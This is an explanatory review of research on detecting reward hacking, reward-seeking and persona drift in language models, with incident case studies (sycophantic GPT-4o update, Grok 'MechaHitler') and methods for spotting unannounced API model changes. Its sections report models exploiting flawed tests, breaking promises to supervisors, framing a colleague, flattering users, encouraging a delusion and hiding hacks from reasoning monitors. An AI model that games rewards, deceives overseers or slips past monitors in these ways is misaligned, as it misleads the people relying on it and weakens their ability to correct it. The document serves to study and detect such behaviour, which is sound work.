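Suppose a model can either solve a coding problem or exploit a flaw in the tests, and at first it uses the exploit once in 10,000 answers. The exploit earns more reward, and each training step multiplies its odds (exploits divided by honest answers) by 1.05. After t steps the odds are 0.0001 × 1.05^t, and the share of exploits follows a logistic curve:

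| Training step | Answers that use the exploit (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 13 |
| 200 | 63 |
| 250 | 95 |

A developer who checked 200 answers at step 50 would have about an 80% chance of finding no exploits. But the log-odds of an exploit grow in a straight line, so a developer who could measure the exploit rate while it was still tiny could estimate when the exploit would take over.

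Real growth may start more slowly and end more suddenly. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. A rare strategy appears in few groups, so it gets few chances to grow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the approximate equation

dL/dt = 2κηg π(1 − π),

where π is the strategy's share of answers and L is its log-odds. The advantage g is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. In the simple example, the right-hand side would be constant. Here, if g stays fixed, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 spends about 99 per cent of its climb to a half below 1 per cent. In the simple example it spends only half of the climb there.

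The Beam team fitted the constant to a single run. They could more accurately predict how behaviours change by combining how common each one was before reinforcement learning with its reward advantage. A developer can make this calculation only for a behaviour they already know how to recognise.

Chance also affects when an exploit takes hold. If the model writes 1,000 answers per step and uses an exploit in 1 of every 10,000, the exploit appears in only about one step in ten, so its rate may start to climb at different times in two runs with the same recipe.

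### Measuring an exploit while it is rare

EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried to track how exploits increase from very low rates. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of some kinds of exploit and tested it on others. The exploit rate was 0.03 per cent at the first checkpoint measured, passed 1 per cent at the fourth, and then rose to 7, 35 and eventually 61 per cent. This was supervised training, so the curve does not show how rewarding exploits would affect their rate.

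Measuring the lowest rates directly took about 10,000 attempts per checkpoint. To use fewer attempts, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words written by a copy trained to exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to write those words itself. The resulting estimates for the first three checkpoints were too low by a factor of between several hundred and 100,000.

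The trend in the estimates was more useful. Computed from early checkpoints alone, it perfectly separated the six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10 per cent from the ten in which it did not. But most of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which the researchers say probably made the task too easy.

The estimates were low because most early exploits seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 per cent of successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, the figure was 17 per cent. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for signs of cheating could therefore miss exploits while they are still rare.

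### When hacking becomes common

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator model judged each of the trained model's answers by responding to questions about it, and these responses determined the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the trained model had learned to write wrong answers that led the evaluator to respond "Yes". Including correct answers for just 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping training early when accuracy fell on a separate test set also avoided it, but did not fix the weakness in the evaluator.

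Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for changes that come before reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems with flawed tests and separately scored its programs on a complete set of tests. The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent. Over the last 60 steps, hacking rose to about 65 per cent of answers, a fast but not instantaneous change.

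At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what flaw it might exploit. Two other models scored the replies. The model improved at these three skills in that order, all before hacking became sustained. Checkpoints with little hacking but a high combined score tended to be followed by heavy hacking.

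A high score can indicate a risk of cheating even when the model rarely cheats. When Beigi and colleagues switched to rewarding real correctness, cheating fell but the score stayed high, and cheating returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward. A high score does not prove that a model will cheat, however, because the skills that help it cheat also help it write programs that pass the tests honestly.

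Ordinary performance scores may give no warning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models whose scores held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common.

### Misalignment after reward hacking

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards also became misaligned on unrelated tasks, much as models do after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team first told the model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked, and models that discovered the hacks then misbehaved in six unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone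 had not raised misalignment, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused it.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the model not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings, but misalignment was much less consistent. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases, averaged over the six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time. A matching model trained without working hacks also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the effect of hacking in that run is uncertain.

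The two larger models also differed from Anthropic's result in that the documents alone made them more misaligned. This weakens the case that reward hacking caused all of their later misbehaviour.

The replication gives little evidence about how abruptly misalignment follows hacking, because the researchers tested every checkpoint for misalignment in only one run. In the others, they chose a single checkpoint just after hacking peaked. A developer who sees hacking start should therefore run broader misalignment tests straight away, without assuming that the model has already changed or that it will.

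Inoculation prompting can reduce the risk by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that doing so no longer means defying the developer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects in other situations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, runs the stage with the most easily gamed reward last, which leaves less time for hacking to grow.

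Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point is less reliable. In the replication, most models still learned to hack under such a penalty. With a stronger penalty, their written reasoning less often mentioned the hack, which would make the hack harder for a monitor to notice.

### Forecasting hacking from training records

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested whether measurements that developers can routinely collect give advance warning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Abahana trained small models this way and compared their answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. Two commercial language models judged how helpful each answer was.

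Abahana classed a transition between checkpoints as reward hacking if the reward rose while the main judge's score fell, and as a collapse if both fell. If the reward fell while the judge's score rose, Abahana classed the transition as the reward model penalising a real improvement. It also recorded when the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions.

Of 1,920 transitions, 127 were reward hacking. The rate was highest, at 14.5 per cent, in a run with no penalty for drifting from the original model. In 3 of 12 training set-ups, the answers to some prompts looked like reward hacking even though no checkpoint did on average.

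Abahana then fitted a statistical model to forecast hacking from measurements taken before each transition. Barez and colleagues highlight three of them:

- Reward-model uncertainty is how much the reward varies when the software randomly switches off parts of the reward model.
- Policy drift is how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those it had before reinforcement learning.
- Output diversity is the share of different words and word pairs in an answer.

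The other inputs were the reward, the judges' scores, how much the judges disagreed, and the answer's length and repetitiveness.

The forecast had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random reward-hacking transition above a random transition without reward hacking 82 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect forecast would score 1.

The number of false alarms depends on how rare hacking is, which ROC-AUC does not account for. The published rates imply that the test set had about 38 cases of hacking among 576 transitions. The forecast caught 30 of them but raised about 180 alarms in total, so about five in six were false. Abahana recommends using the forecast to choose which answers to review, and that seems right.

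Even this result may be too favourable. The strongest predictor of hacking was a high score from the main judge, and a low reward also raised the predicted risk. Abahana counts a transition as hacking when the judge's score falls and the reward rises. Both can happen even if the model has barely changed, because unusually high or low values tend to be followed by more typical ones. Abahana also split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the fitting data and the test data.

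The study does not show whether hacking began abruptly. In the main comparison, checkpoints were 200 steps apart, and a transition could count as hacking after only a tiny change in the scores.

### Falling diversity as a signal

Output diversity takes little computation to monitor, because training already produces the answers. It is also worth checking before reinforcement learning starts, because too much supervised fine-tuning can make a model give nearly the same answer every time, according to Aphale and Liu (2026) in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. All the answers in a group then earn the same reward, which provides no learning signal for GRPO. With groups of eight answers, at least half of the groups have identical rewards once the model solves a problem in less than 8.3 per cent of attempts. Aphale and Liu propose rejecting checkpoints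 whose entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are, is too low.

A fall in diversity, however, is a warning that training will stall, not that behaviour is about to shift. In the two-strategy example, the mix of strategies becomes more varied until the exploit makes up 50 per cent of answers, then less varied. Diversity would therefore start to fall only once the exploit accounted for half of the answers.

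Diversity also falls in healthy runs. *Select and Improve* (2026) lists falling entropy among the recurring effects of reinforcement learning, and *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can make outputs less varied. In Abahana's forecast, a greater variety of single words raised the predicted risk of hacking, while a greater variety of word pairs lowered it. A sudden fall in diversity is a good reason to read a sample of answers, but it is not specific enough to be an alarm for reward hacking.

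### Reward-seeking across one training run

A model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general habit than any single exploit. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because such a model behaves just like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

To test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the users', the researchers fine-tuned copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. For the other, they said the reverse. The researchers then compared the code the two copies wrote.

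The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, successive checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less.

The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. At an early checkpoint, it broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when they said the grader rewarded honesty. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent.

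The trend looks gradual, but four checkpoints are too few to rule out a jump between two of them, and the honesty test compared only two checkpoints. Testing more would take a lot of compute, since the coding tests alone required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Even if reward-seeking grows gradually, it could cause an abrupt shift later. A model that is honest only because it believes graders reward honesty could change its behaviour as soon as that belief changes, without further training.

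The variety of training tasks may help explain why reward-seeking grows. If an exploit works in only one of ten environments, training can strengthen it only there, whereas reward-seeking can be rewarded in all ten. In the two-strategy example, the exploit would need about 1,900 steps, instead of 189, to reach half of the answers in its environment. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. Widening the range of training tasks could therefore make reward-seeking more likely, although Højmark and colleagues describe such widening as the standard remedy when a model learns the wrong goal.

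Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against real training runs. The framework addresses why a trait spreads, which is a separate question from whether it spreads abruptly.

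## Changes of persona in conversation and after an update

A model's character can also change after training. It may shift as a conversation gets longer, although the parameters stay fixed, and this affects only the person in that conversation. It may also shift when the developer changes the parameters, the instructions or the surrounding software, which affects every user at once.

### The Assistant Axis

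After pretraining, developers train a chatbot to play one helpful character, the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how close the model is to that character. Their method is much like the one used for the persona directions in earlier sections, except that it contrasts the Assistant with many other characters instead of a trait with its opposite. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions under five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and again while behaving normally. The axis is the average activation for the normal answers minus the average over the roles.

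The researchers also calculated the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction separated characters such as consultants and reviewers from characters such as ghosts and bards, and it was similar to the Assistant Axis. When the researchers steered the models away from the Assistant end, the models more often gave themselves new names or human life stories.

To follow a conversation, the software projects each answer's average activations onto the axis, which gives one number per turn. This takes little extra computation but requires access to the model's internals.

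### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. The messages that moved them most included emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience.

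In separate case studies, the researchers examined single conversations that ended badly. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried.

To measure the link with harm, the researchers had Qwen and the other models play each of the 275 roles in an opening turn, then asked 440 harmful questions. A model's position after the opening turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful answers, so it accounted for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the share of harmful answers depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

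An alarm based on this axis alone would therefore go off during harmless role-play. A developer could use it to choose which conversations to check, but would need a second measurement to determine whether the new character is dangerous. The model in this experiment was also explicitly told which roles to play, so the same distance might carry a different risk when a model drifts there by itself.

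### Whether the movement is sudden

The average position declines smoothly over a therapy-like conversation. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the models as drifting steadily, but an average over 100 conversations would look smooth even if each one jumped at a different turn.

The users' messages are a better clue. Lu and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these to predict the model's position in its next answer. The messages explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just asked. It can change gradually as the subject does, or jump after a single message.

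In another case study, the user's first message told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and its first answer was already far from the Assistant end. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back. At that point it refused half the time to help the user get a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

If the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, there may be no slow build-up for an early-warning signal to detect. A conversation can still escalate, because an intimate answer invites a more intimate reply. Lu and colleagues did not test individual conversations for change points, so their results don't show how often either pattern occurs.

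Other studies also find drift within conversations, though they define it differently. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on 449 sessions with an assistant for older adults' care. In five of the six types of session, the assistant rarely strayed from its assigned role at the start and did so most often in the later middle of the session. But each lapse lasted only about two turns on average.

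### Tests on newer models

Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models that reason before answering. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction, but to measure how individual features affect a model's persona rather than to follow the persona through a conversation.

The closest test on newer models uses their answers instead of their activations. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the state of real coding sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after a long session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it fitted the usual Assistant manner. The researchers subtracted this score from the one the same model received after meaningless filler text of equal length.

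They gave 23 models the record of one session with 9,643 steps, and 17 of them showed a gap of at least 0.30. For four Claude models, they also measured the early part of the session closely:

| Step in the session | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
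| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.6 seems to shift within 20 steps, a tiny part of the session. However, most figures have a margin of error of about 0.4, so even this rise is only about two standard errors. The evidence against a gradual build-up is stronger, because across 57 sessions the gap was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly.

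Newer models are not consistently steadier. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

These results may be consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding kept models near the Assistant end, because Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with personal questions, which are similar to the messages that cause drift. A model could behave normally throughout a programming task and still answer differently when someone asks it about itself.

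The size of the gap also depends on which model judges the answers. When five judge models scored Sonnet 5's answers, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so even its direction differed between judges. Their scores were more consistent about which models drifted most. A gap on this test is weak evidence of a safety problem, because naming a favourite programming language isn't dangerous.

Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. The model's position on the axis recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. They tried only four steering strengths, including zero, at a single layer. Even so, a developer should not assume that behaviour has returned to normal just because the position has.

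### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues had more success with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 5 and a token's activations project to 3, the software adds 2 units in the Assistant direction. If they project to 7, it changes nothing. The researchers applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

They tested it on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50 per cent. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. Without capping, this kind of prompt succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave success rates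 of about 26 to 35 per cent.

The researchers also replayed the harmful conversations with capping, keeping the users' messages the same. Llama now recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people, and Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion.

The minimum used for capping would make a poor alarm threshold. It is close to the average position of ordinary Assistant answers, so roughly half of those answers would set off the alarm. A developer would need a lower threshold, chosen according to the false-alarm rate on real conversations.

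Another option is to show the measurements to users. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes an interface that displays trait scores and, after each turn, highlights the trait that changed most. Some trait always changes most, so the highlight does not by itself mean that anything unusual has happened.

Some sudden changes happen simply because an AI agent has lost its original instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that lose them when a user resumes a saved session. The old conversation still shows the persona, but no longer includes the instructions that established it. A developer can catch this fault by checking that the instructions are present before each answer, without measuring the persona.

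### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's weekly users as about 500 million.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

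Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts and a comparison with a small group of users. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the experts' doubts.

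The user comparison was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measurements included thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. A more sensitive change detector on those ratings might only have reported an improvement sooner.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They therefore detected the problem about three days after the release began and had fully reversed the update after about five.

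OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and clearer announcements of small changes. Most of these measures apply before release, and none sets an alarm threshold for a model already in use.

A persona monitor could have detected this update's effect by comparing the old and new models on prompts where agreement is harmful, such as a user's description of a rash plan. The developer knows when an update happens, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison is enough. If 5 per cent of the old model's answers and 10 per cent of the new model's were sycophantic, the difference would be more than four standard errors with 1,000 prompts for each model.

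The test would have to use the final combined model, since the separate changes had looked harmless. It should also include conversations with memory switched on, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. A sycophancy direction could supplement the judge's scores, though the developer would need to check that it still works in the updated model. The Assistant Axis might well not have revealed the problem, because an overly agreeable model is still acting as an assistant, and "supportive" is among the traits closest to Llama's normal persona.

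### Grok's change of instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that Grok became susceptible to those posts, including extremist ones, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

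The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Unlike OpenAI, xAI did not list the tests it ran before the update in its explanation.

xAI already had evidence that instructions alone could change Grok's behaviour. In May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

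The instructions may not fully explain the July behaviour either. Maginative, a technology news site, quotes a post in which Musk said that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that the foundation model was taking in "too much garbage". Both accounts can be true if the old instructions triggered behaviour the model had already learned.

Comparing the model's parameters before and after the update would not have revealed the fault, because the parameters had not changed. A monitor would have had to test the complete system, including the instructions and the posts that Grok read, and even then neutral test questions might have missed the fault. A better test would place the same question below an ordinary post and below an extremist one, and measure how much more hostile the second answer was. xAI would have needed to run this test after every software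 change that could affect Grok's input.

Monitoring live replies could also have detected the change. Suppose a classifier normally marks one reply in 10,000 as hateful, and the rate rises to one in 1,000. A CUSUM rule guaranteed to average at least a million replies between false alarms would need about 9,800 replies to detect the rise. A bot writing 10,000 replies an hour would reach that number in about an hour. But hateful replies tend to cluster in the same discussions, so the developer would have to calibrate the rule's threshold on real traffic.

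The problem partly returned with Grok 4, released days later. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname and searched the web when users asked for one. It found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. xAI changed the prompts again and said it was monitoring the model. A test with web search switched off would not have found this fault.

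### OpenAI's goblins

A stranger case came to a head in March 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No test score fell and no training measurement spiked. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1's launch, but Gizmodo reports that this apparently did not concern OpenAI much at the time. OpenAI found the source a few months later, after the habit had become more obvious in GPT-5.4.

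ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward that gave high scores to metaphors about creatures, which was used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. It therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as all the other modes combined. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to those modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the faulty reward.

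Nobody would have built a persona direction for goblins in advance, but counting the words in each release, separately for each personality, would have caught the change. If "goblin" appeared 100 times in a million answers before the update and 275 times in a million after it, the rise would stand out even among 100,000 words tested at once. But many other words would also change, for ordinary reasons such as the news, and someone would still have to decide which changes to investigate. OpenAI, for example, had noticed the early rise in goblins and judged it harmless.

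## Watching a deployed model for unannounced changes

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had its own training records. Outsiders usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in text and returns an answer. The model's name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. Many providers offer numbered versions that are supposed to stay fixed, but customers have no practical way to check. An unannounced change can break a customer's software or spoil a researcher's experiment. It can also undermine the assessment of a regulator who tested the model once and assumed that the company would keep serving it.

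Several kinds of change can affect the answers:

- **Parameters.** The provider trains the model further or serves a different one under the same name.
- **Quantisation.** The provider stores the parameters at lower precision, which saves memory and computing time but can alter some answers.
- **System prompt.** The provider edits the standing instructions, as xAI did with Grok.
- **Serving.** The provider changes the software or hardware that runs the model, or a fault in it sends requests to the wrong servers.
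- **Tools and settings.** The provider changes what the model can search or remember, or how long it reasons before answering.

A reseller may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) propose tests for this.

Public notices can be vague. The first update in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, gave no cause and did not indicate whether answers were slower, failing or worse.

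### ChatGPT's changing answers in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests without any editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

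The decline in programming came from a change of format. The June version added marks that make code display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the pass rate was higher in June (70 per cent) than in March (52 per cent).

The result for primes is also not clear evidence that GPT-4 got worse at identifying them. The first version of the study used only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's score on them fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test, on 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, so each version was mostly guessing the same answer whether or not the number was prime.

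Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version got 70 per cent of those right. But about two-thirds of the composite numbers in their range are divisible by 2 or 5, which can be seen from the last digit. The way GPT-4 followed instructions did change, though. The prompt told it to think step by step, but its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4.

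These results show why it helps to separate three findings: that something behind the interface has changed, that the system now responds differently to the requests people make, and that the new responses serve some stated purpose less well. GPT-4's new code format was worse for a customer whose software ran the output directly, but did no harm to someone reading it in a chat window. Other changes were improvements, at least for safety. When the researchers used a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-4 directly answered 78 per cent of sensitive questions in March but only 31 per cent in June.

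### Tracking next-token probabilities

The cheapest monitors check only whether the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Almost any change to the model's parameters shifts these numbers, even if the most likely token stays the same.

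The numbers also vary when nothing has changed. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation, as does the machine that runs it. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Collect one set of samples from before a given moment and another from after it.
2. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from a sample's list, use the lowest value in that list.
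3. For each token, take the size of the difference between the two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −2.0 and −3.0 before, and −1.5, −0.8 and −4.1 after. The absolute differences are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1, so the statistic is 1.1.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Its ROC-AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test in which models repeatedly answered 100 algebra questions. A year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with the method and $332 with the algebra questions. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because, in these tests, it moved the parameters hundreds to thousands of times less than full fine-tuning did.

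The team then checked 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared adjacent windows of 24 samples and reported a change when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. A value of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule misses many changes the method could detect in the laboratory. It could also miss a gradual rollout, because each pair of windows would contain only part of the change.

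The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available parameters. No provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The false-alarm rate and the number of missed changes are therefore unknown.

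Even a correct alarm may signal an unimportant change. In one case, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompt and keep returning the old log probabilities.

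### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the tokens a model outputs. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses among possible tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. For most prompts, a small change in the model does not affect that choice, so the answer reveals almost nothing about whether the model has changed.

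The exceptions are "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score. Suppose a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, and it would take about 160,000 samples for the difference to reach two standard errors. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises the probability to 99.995 per cent, so a few samples are enough to detect it.

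To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. They sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes three samples from each of five prompts, or 15 tokens of output. If a change to the model has broken the ties, each prompt gives the same answer all three times. With an unchanged model and exact ties, the chance of this happening for all five prompts is only about 1 in 1,000.

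On altered open models, this method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival method that used only output text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78 per cent of them.

In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI confirms one of them in its public changelog, which records that it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This confirmation is better evidence than there is for any of the 37 earlier alarms, but it covers only one case, and a complete change of model is easier to detect than a small update. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so a live alarm using their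 rule would come at least four days late.

### Comparing features of the text

Neither method shows how the answers have changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured features that a person can interpret, such as word count, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each feature. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40 per cent of the old texts but 60 per cent of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 0.2.

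Word count, tone and the share of long words distinguished the models well. Readability and the use of common verbs were less reliable. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, also worked well but took more computation.

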